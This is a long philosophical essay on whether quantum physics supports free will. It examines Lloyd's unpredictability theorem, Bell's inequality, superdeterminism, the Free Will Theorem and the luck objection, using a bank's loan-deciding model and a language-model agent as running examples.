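Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that, given any program and any loan application, correctly predicts whether the program will approve or refuse the application. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that gives the predictor the application and a description of Contrary itself, waits for the answer and does the opposite. Any answer the predictor gives will be wrong, and if it never answers, it has also failed. So no predictor can be right about every program. Lloyd's proof, which this example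 illustrates, adapts Turing's result that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers programs that must answer within a fixed number of steps, with silence counting as "no". Running such a program until its deadline reveals its answer, but no general method can always give the answer before the deadline. If one could, Contrary could consult it, reverse the answer in time and make the prediction false. Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than carrying it out.

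Lloyd sometimes states this too strongly, saying that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must do at least as much work as the decider. The theorem is about methods that work for every decider, and particular decisions can be much easier to predict. If a program counts to a million and then prints "refuse", anyone can predict what it will print by reading its last line. Lloyd gives a human example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order his usual half plate of chile rellenos.

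Aaronson has little interest in this kind of unpredictability, because it doesn't stop one agent from predicting another. The predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent it predicts, and must keep the prediction secret until the decision is made. Contrary can defeat a prediction only by reading it. The bank could run a copy of its model on a faster computer, seal the result in an envelope and open it after the original has finished. The bank's model may therefore be unpredictable in Lloyd's sense, but it isn't in Aaronson's.

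### Lloyd's test and a language-model agent

Lloyd turns his result into a test that a decider gives itself. It has four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd says that anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. A thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself. He thinks that a computer's operating system meets the criteria, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs.

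Suppose the bank now uses an agent, a language model inside a program that lets it keep files, run code and call other software. Lloyd counts anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a result as a decider, so the agent is one. By "recursive reasoning" he means any process that a computer could in principle simulate, so the answer to the second question is also yes. The agent can partially model itself, because it can describe how it would treat an applicant, or run code that sends the application to another copy of the same model.

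The fourth question is harder. If the agent sends the application to a copy with the same instructions and seed, the copy's answer shows what the agent would have recommended. But the copy has to make the decision to produce that answer, as Lloyd's theorem would lead us to expect. Once the agent has read the answer, its input differs from the copy's, so it may recommend something else. The agent might not need a copy to predict routine decisions correctly, such as refusing anyone who submits a forged payslip. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, but his theorem rules out only predicting every decision, so an honest agent should probably answer the fourth question "often, but not always".

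We also can't learn much from what the agent says. A model trained on human writing might say that it never knows its decisions in advance only because people say this. Lloyd acknowledges that a trivial machine could be built to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, but he doesn't mind, because the test is meant to inform the one taking it. The bank would learn more by giving the agent short summaries of several hundred applications, asking it to predict its recommendations, and then having it assess the full files. A different model could also predict the agent's recommendations from the same summaries. If the agent did no better than the other model, it would have shown no special insight into its own decisions.

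Even an honest pass would only be evidence that the agent believes it has free will, assuming it has beliefs. Lloyd says passing doesn't require consciousness, and that his results are neutral between the main philosophical positions. A compatibilist can take the results to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain an illusion.

### Kalai's argument from noise

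In *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022), the mathematician Gil Kalai distinguishes more sharply between people and programs. He argues that large quantum computers are impossible in principle, and that this leaves room for free will.

Unwanted interactions, called noise, disturb the qubits in every quantum device. Engineers hope to counter this with error-correcting codes, which spread the information in one qubit over many. The codes help only if the noise is below a certain threshold, and Kalai argues that no device can get below it. He also argues that the output of a device above the threshold is so sensitive to small changes in the noise that nobody can predict even its probabilities. He calls this chaos and identifies it with Knightian uncertainty. Since the quantum processes in a brain are presumably more complex than a device with a dozen qubits, he concludes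 that nobody could predict even the probabilities of a person's choices. He says that a chess program's next move, by contrast, is easy to predict.

Kalai recognises that being unable to predict a choice doesn't make it open. To get from unpredictability to openness, he asks what physical description of an imagined woman, Alice, would fix her future. It would have to include her surroundings, then whatever affects those surroundings, and eventually the whole universe. He thinks that past and future lose their causal meaning at that scale, so no meaningful description of Alice settles what she will do. He adds that a small quantum computer's future is open in the same way, though it has no will, so the argument allows for freedom but doesn't show that anyone has it.

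Some of his evidence comes from Sycamore, a Google quantum chip. He and two colleagues compared the first and second halves of half a million outputs from 12 of its qubits, and found that they differed more than random halves of the same data would. This shows that the chip's behaviour changed over time, but the change could have an ordinary cause that engineers could find and measure, like the drift in Aaronson's laser, so it does not by itself show that the uncertainty was Knightian.

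Kalai wrote in 2022 that progress on error correction had not yet put his theory under strain, but later results have strained it considerably. In 2024, Google researchers reported that they had stored a qubit's worth of information in square grids of 9, 25 and 49 qubits on a newer chip called Willow, using additional qubits to check for errors. The error rate roughly halved with each increase in size, and the largest grid preserved the information more than twice as long as the chip's best single qubit. Errors should fall like this only when the noise is below the threshold. Storing one qubit is still far from running a large quantum computer, but Kalai had argued that even good error-correcting codes were impossible. If the result stands, his argument that brains are unpredictable fails. Brains may still be unpredictable for other reasons, including Aaronson's, which doesn't depend on quantum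 computers being impossible.

### Deliberation needs copies

Aaronson thinks that being easy to copy counts against a program's freedom. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that an agent must be able to copy information. On their account, an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one.

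Someone deciding whether to walk to campus might think there is a 0.8 chance of rain. She values the exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if that is worth more. To compare the options, she has to use the same information about the weather and the bus once for each option. An ordinary computer can read a stored number repeatedly. But if the information is an unknown quantum state, one calculation uses it up, and the no-cloning theorem prevents the agent from copying it beforehand.

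Imperfect copies don't help much. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 0.5 for a random guess. The best general method of turning one qubit into two gives each copy a fidelity of 0.83. With ten copies this falls to 0.7, and it approaches 0.67 as the number grows. So the more options the agent considers, the worse its information about each.

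Adlam and colleagues also show that a purely quantum agent would choose badly even if its surroundings supplied unlimited perfect copies. In one example, the agent wants a qubit to be 0 and can either flip it or leave it alone. The qubit is 0 with probability 0.75, so the agent should leave it alone. But its comparison of the two options ends up in a superposition, and it carries out a mixture of actions that succeeds with probability only 0.625, so it would have done better not to deliberate. The problem disappears if the agent knows in advance that every qubit it meets will be definitely 0 or definitely 1, because it can then copy them perfectly and always choose correctly. However, such qubits amount to classical information.

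This makes it harder to regard the photon in the bank's chip as the subject of a decision, which Melnikova and Surov's definitions suggest it is. A single photon cannot model its situation and compare several futures. Even the more capable quantum machines that Melnikova and Surov expect would need classical parts to deliberate. They could reply that this account of agency is too demanding, and Adlam and colleagues accept that biologists use looser ones. But deliberation is a large part of the difference between the loan officer and a coin.

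The conflict with Aaronson is less direct, because he does not treat the brain as purely quantum. The officer could store what she knows about the applicant and compare the options classically, with a freebit affecting the result only at the end. But a sufficiently advanced scanner could then copy everything she used in deliberating. The copy would have her memories, her values and her view of the applicant, and would weigh the case in the same way. The no-cloning theorem would protect only the freebit from being copied. Aaronson says that freebits can be more than a glorified random number generator, and admits that this is a strange claim. If the officer's reasons can all be copied, it is hard to see what the freebits contribute beyond randomness.

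### Whether freedom needs unpredictability

List objects that unpredictability is neither needed for free will nor helpful to it. His example of a predictable choice of soft drink is trivial, but the point seems to hold for serious decisions too. Colleagues who know the loan officer is honest can be certain that she will turn down a bribe, and we don't usually think an honest person is less free than someone who might take it.

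Unpredictability could even make an agent less free. Suppose the officer's verdicts on identical applications began to vary, and nobody could give odds for the next one. The bank would probably conclude that she was losing control of her work. In List's terms, she would lack causal control over the variation, because it would come from a disturbance from the early universe and not from her beliefs or intentions.

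Aaronson finds it hard to see why, if a machine could predict everything a person did, we would still speak of her free will rather than admit that we fully understood her behavior. But a prediction can be accurate without explaining the behavior it predicts. When the bank reruns its model with the same seed, it learns that the model will refuse the applicant, but not why. A perfect copy of the officer would likewise predict her verdict without explaining it. We would still have to ask the copy for its reasons, and if it gave the same ones she did, we could as easily conclude that both had decided as that neither had.

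## Whether quantum physics shows that the future is open or assumes it

Melnikova and Surov's first premise is that quantum outcomes stay open until they occur. *Subjectness of Intelligence* treats this as an assumption, but in the law article they argue for it briefly: even someone who knows a system's state perfectly can't predict what the system will do. This is true if "state" means the quantum state, which physicists use to calculate probabilities. But people who reject the premise think the quantum state leaves something out, so the argument assumes what they deny.

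### What the theory gives and what an interpretation adds

Physicists need two rules from quantum theory to predict an experiment. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic and describes how a system's state changes while nobody measures it. The Born rule gives the probability of each result, such as one half for each detector at the half-silvered mirror. Neither rule settles whether anything had already fixed what a particular photon would do. Physicists have to add an interpretation to answer that, and the main interpretations disagree.

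Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. In the best-known one, which Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, each particle jumps to a definite position about once every 300 million years on average. A detector contains so many particles that one of them jumps within a fraction of a microsecond, giving the whole detector a definite reading. The jumps happen by chance, so the outcome is open until one occurs.

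In Bohm's pilot-wave theory, a particle always has a definite position and a wave guides it. If an electron enters a device that deflects it up or down, its exact starting position determines which way it goes, so the outcome is already settled. The Born rule describes how starting positions vary over many runs. The theory implies that nobody can learn a starting position precisely enough to predict the outcome better than the Born rule does.

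The many-worlds interpretation keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds no jumps or hidden positions. Both results happen, each in its own branch, and the observer splits too. Many-worlds fits the premise badly, even though no hidden fact determines which result "the" observer will see. Melnikova and Surov define a subject as someone who turns one of several possible futures into reality, but in many-worlds every possible future becomes real.

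QBism, which Christopher Fuchs helped to develop, treats a quantum state as one person's betting odds on her own future experiences. Its defenders think a measurement produces something new that nothing had fixed beforehand, so they accept the premise that the future is open. But they also think the probabilities are personal, so Melnikova and Surov could adopt QBism only if they called the outcome objectively open and its odds subjective.

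Collapse theories predict slight departures from standard quantum theory, and experimenters who looked for these have ruled out some versions. The other three interpretations make the same predictions, so physicists can't choose among them by experiment.

### Bell's inequality

In 1964 John Bell proved that a hidden-variable theory can reproduce the predictions of quantum theory only by giving up an assumption such as locality. Experimenters most often use a version of his result called the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

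A source sends one photon to Alice and another to Bob, two experimenters some distance apart. Alice sets her filter to one of two angles, A1 or A2, and Bob sets his to B1 or B2. Each records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. E(A1, B1) is the average product of their results when they use A1 and B1. It is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree. The quantity to measure is

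S = E(A1, B1) + E(A1, B2) + E(A2, B1) − E(A2, B2).

Suppose that a hidden state fixes what each photon would do at each angle, and that Alice's result doesn't depend on Bob's setting or his on hers. Each pair of photons then carries four numbers, one for each angle, and its contribution to S is

A1 × (B1 + B2) + A2 × (B1 − B2).

If B1 and B2 are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is 2 or −2 in both cases, so the average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2.

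The averaging step depends on measurement independence. Alice and Bob can use only one combination of angles on each pair of photons, so the four terms of S come from four different batches of pairs. The limit holds only if the four batches have the same mix of hidden states, which requires the settings to be uncorrelated with those states.

For suitably entangled photons, quantum theory predicts that E is the cosine of twice the angle between the filters. If Alice uses 0 and 45 degrees and Bob uses 22.5 and −22.5, the filters are 22.5 degrees apart in three combinations, each with an E of 0.707. In the fourth they are 67.5 degrees apart, and E is −0.707. S is therefore 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, about 2.83. Experiments have repeatedly found values above 2.

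The limit applies to local theories that include chance as well as to deterministic ones, so experiments that exceed it do not show that nature is indeterministic. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, treat the two kinds of local theory as equivalent, since any chance element can count as one more hidden variable whose value nobody knows. The experiments rule out the combination of locality and measurement independence.

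*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) divides the locality assumption in two. Under parameter independence, the odds of Alice's results, given the hidden state, don't depend on Bob's setting. Under outcome independence, they don't depend on his result either. Standard quantum theory violates outcome independence, because Bob's result gives information about Alice's even to someone who knows the quantum state. In pilot-wave theory, outcomes are determined but parameter independence is violated, so turning Bob's filter can instantly affect Alice's photon. This fits awkwardly with relativity, which has no single standard for which events happen at the same instant, but it doesn't contradict any experiment.

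Abellán and colleagues also argue that if Bob could predict his results from information available beforehand, he could use their correlation with Alice's to send her messages faster than light. Anyone who rules out such messages and accepts measurement independence should therefore conclude that nobody can predict the results. But in pilot-wave theory the results are fixed even though nobody can predict them, so showing that the future is open requires a further argument.

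### Giving up measurement independence

A determinist who wants to keep locality can drop measurement independence instead. Bell called this superdeterminism. In *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, Waegell (2026) notes that Bell meant the word to describe restrictions on the experimenters' free will, but that physicists now apply it to any theory that systematically violates statistical independence.

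The Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft is its best-known defender. He thinks nature may be like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and that quantum theory is a statistical description of what the cells do. If so, Alice could have set her filter differently only if the world had been different from its beginning. 't Hooft argues that we cannot assume the photon's hidden state would have stayed the same in that case.

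This shows that the settings could be correlated with the hidden state, but not that they are. The past may fix two things, such as a loan applicant's income and the random seed in the bank's computer, without making either informative about the other. *Constraints on determinism* (Cator and Landsman, 2014) describes a world whose complete state fixes Alice's and Bob's settings and results, and separately assumes that the settings are independent of the relevant hidden variable. Determinism allows that assumption, so superdeterminism requires more than determinism. One description quoted in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) adds atypical initial conditions for the universe.

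Michael Hall calculated in 2010 that a local deterministic theory would need only a small amount of dependence. To see why, we can imagine that each pair of photons carries one of four cards listing its results. To raise S, the results should agree in the first three combinations and disagree in the fourth, but every card fails in one of the four.

| Card | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Fails when the settings are |
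| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | A1 and B1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A1 and B2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | A2 and B1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | A2 and B2 |

If each card turns up a quarter of the time whatever the settings, the photons succeed in 75% of runs and S is 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2. Suppose instead that the card that fails for the settings in use turns up 14.6% of the time, and each of the others 28.5%. The photons then succeed in 85.4% of runs, and S is 4 × (0.854 − 0.146), or 2.83. Changing the settings shifts a probability of only about 0.14 from one card to another. Hall found that a shift of this size, which he calculated as a 14% loss of measurement independence, is enough to reproduce the quantum correlations at every angle. By another measure, the settings and the hidden state need to share only about a fifteenth of a bit of information.

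So Bell's argument requires measurement independence to hold quite closely, and a superdeterminist can fairly say that a slight failure would be enough to undermine it. But that failure would have to take exactly the right form every time, however Alice and Bob arrived at their settings.

In 1976 Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected that this kind of doubt would undermine experiments in general. Suppose that doctors use random numbers to assign patients to a drug or a placebo, and the patients on the drug do better. Someone could always say that the random numbers were correlated with which patients were going to recover anyway. If we took this seriously without special evidence, no trial could show that a drug works. Superdeterminists reply that the dependence affects only quantum measurements. Drug trials would then remain reliable, but superdeterminists would need a theory that explains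 why the dependence is limited in this way. So far they have mostly offered simplified models.

Recent work also separates measurement independence from free will. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) sets out seven theses that can't all be true, and lists rejecting measurement independence as one way to make the rest consistent. It notes that people can dispute whether this would deprive the experimenters of free will, and describes an approach that relaxes measurement independence but still treats the settings as coming from outside the theory. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes superdeterminism, in which the hidden state constrains the settings, from retrocausal theories, which also violate statistical independence. In a retrocausal theory, Alice's later choice could affect the photon's earlier state, so her choice need not be fixed in advance.

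*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* reports a wide consensus that superdeterminism threatens free will no more than ordinary determinism does. But the paper argues that Bell's worry was justified on some modern versions of compatibilism, because Alice would not be free to choose a different setting for a particular batch of photons, though she would still be free to do many other things.

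### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen tried to derive the openness of nature from the freedom of experimenters without using probabilities. In *The Free Will Theorem* (2006), they claim that if any experimenters have a little free will, elementary particles must have some too. They strengthened the result in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), which rests on three axioms about spin-1 particles.

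The first axiom, SPIN, is that measuring a certain kind of particle along three directions at right angles to one another always gives two 1s and one 0. The second, TWIN, is that physicists can prepare two such particles to give the same result whenever two experimenters measure them along the same direction. The third, MIN, is that when the two measurements are too far apart for light to get from either to the other in time, each experimenter can choose a direction freely without affecting the other's particle.

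In Conway and Kochen's example, Alice is on Earth and chooses one of 40 sets of three directions, while Bob is on Mars, at least five light-minutes away, and chooses one of 33 single directions. Suppose that the past fixes how Bob's particle would respond to each direction. MIN implies that Alice's choice doesn't affect these responses, so we can list a 0 or a 1 for each of the 33 directions. TWIN implies that Alice's particle must give the answers on the same list, and SPIN requires each of her 40 sets to contain two 1s and one 0. Kochen and Ernst Specker discovered in the 1960s that some puzzles of this type have no solution, and in this one, every way of filling in the list gets at least one set wrong. So the past doesn't fix the particles' responses.

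The proof depends on Bob being able to choose any of the 33 directions while the past stays the same. If the past allowed him only one, the list would need only one entry and there would be no contradiction. Conway and Kochen call a choice free if it is not a function of the past, so critics have called the argument circular. *Free will in the Free Will Theorem* (2025), a conference abstract that follows the philosopher Christian Wüthrich, objects that anyone who assumes undetermined choices has already assumed indeterminism.

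Conway and Kochen expected the objection that their theorem assumes the freedom it is meant to prove, and they answered it with a joke. An angler uses a minnow to catch a bass, and a simpleton says he saw the angler put the fish in. They mean that they assume a tiny amount of freedom, in a few experimenters, and derive freedom all over the universe. This is a good defence of the theorem as a conditional statement, since a result can be interesting even if it assumes something similar. It doesn't help against a determinist, who denies that the experimenters have any freedom.

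Cator and Landsman, who call the original contradiction "almost circular", offer a better answer. They let the complete state of the world determine the experimenters' choices and assume only that every combination of settings and hidden variable occurs in some possible state, and the contradiction still follows. Landsman stresses in *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem* (2016) that this version doesn't presuppose indeterminism. But one can accept it and still keep determinism by giving up one of the other assumptions. Pilot-wave theory, for example, drops the assumption that a distant choice makes no difference.

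Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, claims to need no free choice. In his version, a computer holds the supposed list of responses and goes through the 40 sets in a fixed order. It stops at the first set whose entries break the SPIN rule and has the apparatus measure the particle along that set's directions. The measurement must give an allowed result, so the list was wrong. Kochen is right that nobody has to choose anything here. But he still assumes measurement independence, meaning that the same list applies whichever set the apparatus measures. A superdeterminist would say that the hidden state needs to fix only the answers to the measurement that takes place.

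Conway and Kochen argue that their theorem also excludes theories in which particles respond at random, because all the random numbers could be drawn in advance, which would fix the responses after all. *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues, 2009) shows that this is a mistake. The experimenters' choices can combine in 40 × 33 = 1,320 ways, each with its own odds for the results, so drawing the results in advance would take 1,320 lists. Selecting the right list would require information about both experimenters' choices at once, which violates MIN. If the results are instead produced only when the measurements happen, each particle's odds can be the same whatever the distant experimenter does, so the axioms allow chance. *Comment on "The Free Will Theorem"* (Tumulka, 2007) adds that Conway and Kochen can't save locality by giving up determinism,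 because Bell's theorem already excludes locality.

The theorem also has less experimental support than Bell's inequality. Cator and Landsman noted in 2014 that nobody had carried out the experiment with pairs of spin-1 particles, although quantum theory makes clear predictions about it. The particles' behaviour has been called "free will", but *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) suggests that experimenters have an active kind of freedom and particles at most a passive one. Whether an outcome is open is a separate question from whether anyone chose it.

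### Settings from volunteers and from starlight

Bell once suggested letting people choose the settings on a whim. Abellán and colleagues tried this on 30 November 2016 in the BIG Bell Test. Over the whole project, about 100,000 volunteers made 97,347,490 choices in an online game, typing 0s and 1s as unpredictably as they could while a program tried to guess their next key. For 12 hours on the day of the test, servers received more than 1,000 choices a second and passed them to 12 laboratories on five continents, which used them to set the equipment in 13 experiments.

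The volunteers' choices were not very random. They typed 0 about 52.4% of the time and switched keys about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for fair coin tosses. Bell's argument allows such patterns, as long as the choices are uncorrelated with the hidden states of the particles.

Most of the experiments strongly violated the limits that local hidden variables impose. Some, including experiments in Vienna and Munich, also compared human choices with machine-generated ones.

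| Laboratory | S with human choices | S with machine choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna | 2.639 ± 0.008 | 2.643 ± 0.006 |
| Munich | 2.427 ± 0.022 | 2.413 ± 0.022 |

In both cases the difference is well within the experimental error.

A group in Shanghai measured how strongly a local theory would have to constrain the volunteers' choices. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) describes the method, which uses the lowest probability that any combination of settings can have, given the hidden state. This probability is 0.25 if the four combinations are equally likely and independent of the hidden state. The results excluded local theories in which it was above about 0.10, with an uncertainty of 0.05. A local theory would therefore have to make some combinations much rarer than the volunteers' typing suggests.

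One weakness of the test was that a signal could have carried a volunteer's choice to both detectors. Light can cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, much less time than the choice took to reach a laboratory and set the equipment. The organisers relied on sending the same choices to many different experiments at once, since any such influence would have had to work in all of them. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) accepts that the experiments violated local realism but notes that most of them needed additional assumptions.

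Abellán and colleagues argue that human choices close a loophole that physical devices can't, because hidden variables might influence a device but can't influence a free choice. This is true if the volunteers' choices were free in the sense of being independent of everything earlier. A determinist will say that the past could have influenced the volunteers' brains as easily as a machine. The test can't show that she is wrong, because its advantage over tests with machines depends on the assumption she rejects.

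Experimenters can also base the settings on light from very far away. In 2017 Johannes Handsteiner and colleagues in Vienna pointed telescopes at stars in the Milky Way and used the colour of each arriving photon to choose between two measurement angles. Their results violated the CHSH inequality by more than seven standard deviations. The stars are so distant that anything coordinating the settings with the entangled photons would have had to act at least about 600 years earlier, provided that nothing had tampered with the starlight on its way.

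A year later, Dominik Rauch and colleagues used light that two large telescopes on La Palma collected from quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Their results violated the inequality by 9.3 standard deviations and pushed the latest time for such an influence back to about 7.8 billion years ago. They estimated that this excluded 96% of the region of space and time from which an influence could have reached the experiment. A superdeterminist can still place the common cause in the remaining 4%, which includes the beginning of the universe. Abellán and colleagues accept that no experiment can test the claim that initial conditions fixed everything, including choices.

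### The freedom that the experiments require

Volunteers, quasars and laboratory devices can all supply the settings because "free choice" has a technical meaning here. Abellán and colleagues explain that Bell's "free variables" are quantities that a theory takes from outside instead of calculating. The mathematics requires statistical independence, meaning that knowing the settings must not help anyone guess the hidden state. Waegell argues that individual measurements must be representative of the overall statistics, and that this standard ultimately defines freedom and independence, whether people or random processes choose the settings.

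An ordinary random number generator can meet this standard. The toy generator from the bank example gave 0.70, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.11 from the seed 3. If Alice used A1 for numbers below 0.5 and A2 for the rest, her first four settings would be A2, A2, A1 and A1. The seed fixes all of them, but they would meet the standard as long as the photons' hidden states were independent of the seed. Conway and Kochen also say that a program with a pseudo-random generator could replace their human choosers, unless we believe the "ridiculous" idea that the particles have access to the program. They add that a stubborn determinist could still say that the choice of generator was fixed from the beginning of time, and they say that free will is needed to answer him. But he would need to show that the generator's output is correlated with the particles, and a human choice could be correlated with them too.

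The bank's language model could therefore choose the settings in a Bell experiment just as well as the loan officer could. The physics gives no special role to conscious choosers, and a violation of Bell's inequality when people choose the settings is not evidence that people have a freedom that computers lack.

This makes the argument that quantum outcomes are open less circular than critics of the free will theorem suggest. Someone who accepts measurement independence, single outcomes and no influence between distant settings and results can infer that the past doesn't fix the outcomes, without assuming that anybody's choices are open. But experiments haven't established any of these assumptions, and Melnikova and Surov may not be able to rely on the third. They write that "non-local informational ties" link particles, and they extend the idea to ties between husbands and wives or friends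 and enemies. The only drawback of pilot-wave theory that *Subjectness of Intelligence* mentions is nonlocality. If the ties allow one particle to affect another at a distance, Melnikova and Surov can't reject the theory for allowing the same thing, and they would need another reason to think that quantum outcomes are open.

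## Whether an undetermined outcome is anyone's choice

Suppose Melnikova and Surov find such a reason, and that the loan officer's verdict depends on an open quantum outcome in her brain. They still need their second premise, that a subject settles the outcome. If nothing settles it, the verdict seems no more up to her than the result of a coin toss. Philosophers call this the luck objection, and it is a problem for libertarian accounts of free will whether or not they involve quantum theory.

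### Rewinding the decision

Peter van Inwagen, who helped develop the Consequence Argument, is a libertarian. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he compares having free will to being able to take more than one fork in a road. But he also devised the best-known version of the luck objection.

In 2000 Peter van Inwagen imagined a woman called Alice who hesitates between lying and telling the truth. After she decides, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before her decision and lets it run again, many times over. An online article, *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, quotes his figures. After 1,001 replays, Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Her character, memories and reasons are the same at the start of every replay, so they don't explain why she lies in one and not in the next. Anyone watching would come to think the next result was a matter of chance. If the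 replays are a matter of chance, so was her original decision, because nothing God did later could change how it came about.

If a photon chip supplies the draws, the bank could run this experiment on its own model by restoring it to the same state 1,000 times. The model would refuse the applicant about 245 times, and nobody would say that it controls which runs those are. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish the undetermined actions they call free from openly randomised outcomes like these.

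Van Inwagen assumes that the proportion of lies would settle down. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, treats this as only one possible result. Alice might do the same thing every time, or the proportion might keep drifting. A critic could take the first result as a sign that something had fixed her choice, and the second as a sign that she was erratic. If every possible record counts against her, the record can't show that she lacks control. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but the objection doesn't depend on them. It requires only that Alice lies in one replay and not in another, and that nothing about her explains the difference.

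*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* objects that van Inwagen lets indeterminism produce the action directly. In a two-stage model, chance first affects which options come to mind, and the agent's reasons then select one. A program could easily do this. The bank's model might draw five draft recommendations at random, and a fixed rule might pick the best. But by Melnikova and Surov's definitions, a rule only calculates. A two-stage model may be a good account of free will, but it moves the indeterminism out of the step they call a decision.

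### What the Born rule leaves for a chooser

Quantum theory makes the objection more precise, because the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose that in each of 1,000 cases the officer's brain is in a state that leads to refusal with a probability of 0.9. We should expect about 100 approvals. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from what we expect, is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. If some subject within her saw good reasons to approve 200 applicants and did so, the total would be more than ten standard deviations too high, and quantum theory would be wrong about her brain. If the subject never departs from the expected pattern, we can explain the outcomes equally well without it.

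The subject might try to keep the total at 100 and choose only which applicants get approval. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have an excellent excuse for their missed payments, and she approves exactly those. The total is right, but the Born rule also applies to any group we can pick out beforehand. It predicts about 10 approvals among the 100 applicants with excuses, and the standard deviation is 3, so 100 approvals would be 30 standard deviations too many. The excuses can affect her verdicts without breaking physical law only if her brain registers them. But then her brain was in a different state in those cases, and the probability of refusal was not 0.9.

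A subject who regularly pushed outcomes in the direction she preferred would leave a pattern that quantum theory forbids, even though a brain is probably never in exactly the same state twice. This is because we can add up the predictions for different states. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 in 500 cases and 0.6 in another 500, we should expect 750 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 12.8.

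A libertarian can reply that reasons change the probabilities. When the officer finds a forged payslip, the probability that she will refuse might rise to 0.999. If the missed payments turn out to be the bank's own error, it might fall to 0.05. This breaks no law of physics, and reasons would surely have to work this way in a quantum brain. But the reasons then affect only the probabilities, before the outcome occurs. They explain why the officer was very unlikely to approve the forger, but if she approves him anyway, nothing about her explains why she did so this time. The facts in an application also change the probabilities in the bank's model, so the reply doesn't show that the officer has anything the model lacks.

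Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum theory, had made a similar objection by the early 1950s. He argued that an agent who interfered with quantum statistics would break a law of nature, just as one who interfered with Newtonian mechanics would. According to a note in *Subjectness of Intelligence*, he rejected quantum uncertainty as a basis for free will because he feared it would make conduct "haphazard". The note's answer is that natural constraints keep conduct from being haphazard, and so make free choice possible instead of suppressing it.

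Melnikova and Surov suggest in their law article what such constraints might be. They describe an open outcome as a choice between several algorithms that are ready to run. On their account, a friend's "yes" or "no" sets off its own chain of consequences, and without these the uncertainty would be of no interest. They are right that nobody could choose sensibly if actions had no reliable effects. But a roulette wheel has constraints too. The ball can stop only in certain pockets, and the casino's rules attach a definite payout to each. Constraints of this kind determine the options and their consequences, but they don't mean that anyone is choosing.

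Another possibility is that choosers are free to depart from the odds but never do. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argued in 2001 that this would be a coincidence too wild to believe. If physics gave some kind of brain event a probability of 0.32, people's free choices would have to produce it close to 32% of the time, although nothing made them do so. One could answer that 0.32 measures how strongly people incline towards that choice, so the match is no coincidence. But someone with that inclination may still go either way, so the problem raised by Alice's replays remains.

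So premise 2 adds either a chooser who breaks quantum theory or one who makes no detectable difference. The second kind could still exist, but quantum theory gives us no reason to believe in one, and Melnikova and Surov were relying on quantum theory to give human freedom a firmer basis than ethics could.

### Trying to do both things

Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, tried to answer the luck objection without adding any special kind of cause. His best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help out of conscience, but she also wants to keep going out of ambition. According to Kane, she tries to make both choices at once, and each effort interferes with the other. The conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, so neither effort is certain to succeed. Whichever one does, she has succeeded in something she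 was trying to do, for her own reasons.

Kane supports this with cases in which someone succeeds despite a risk of failure. Suppose an assassin shoots at a prime minister, and an undetermined twitch in his arm could make him miss. If the shot kills the prime minister, nobody excuses the assassin on the grounds that he might have missed. Kane thinks the businesswoman is likewise responsible whichever way her struggle ends. In his view, struggles like hers form a person's character, and later actions that come from that character can be free even if the person could not have acted otherwise.

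The assassin, however, had only one aim, and chance could only frustrate it. The businesswoman has two, so one succeeds and the other fails by chance, and nothing further that she does determines which. Pereboom calls this the problem of the disappearing agent. Kane accepted that she can't control in advance which effort will succeed, and that indeterminism reduces her control over both. On his account, either choice would still be her own, because it would express something she wanted and worked for. But Melnikova and Surov's subject is supposed to turn one possible future into reality, and Kane doesn't show that the businesswoman selects which future that will be.

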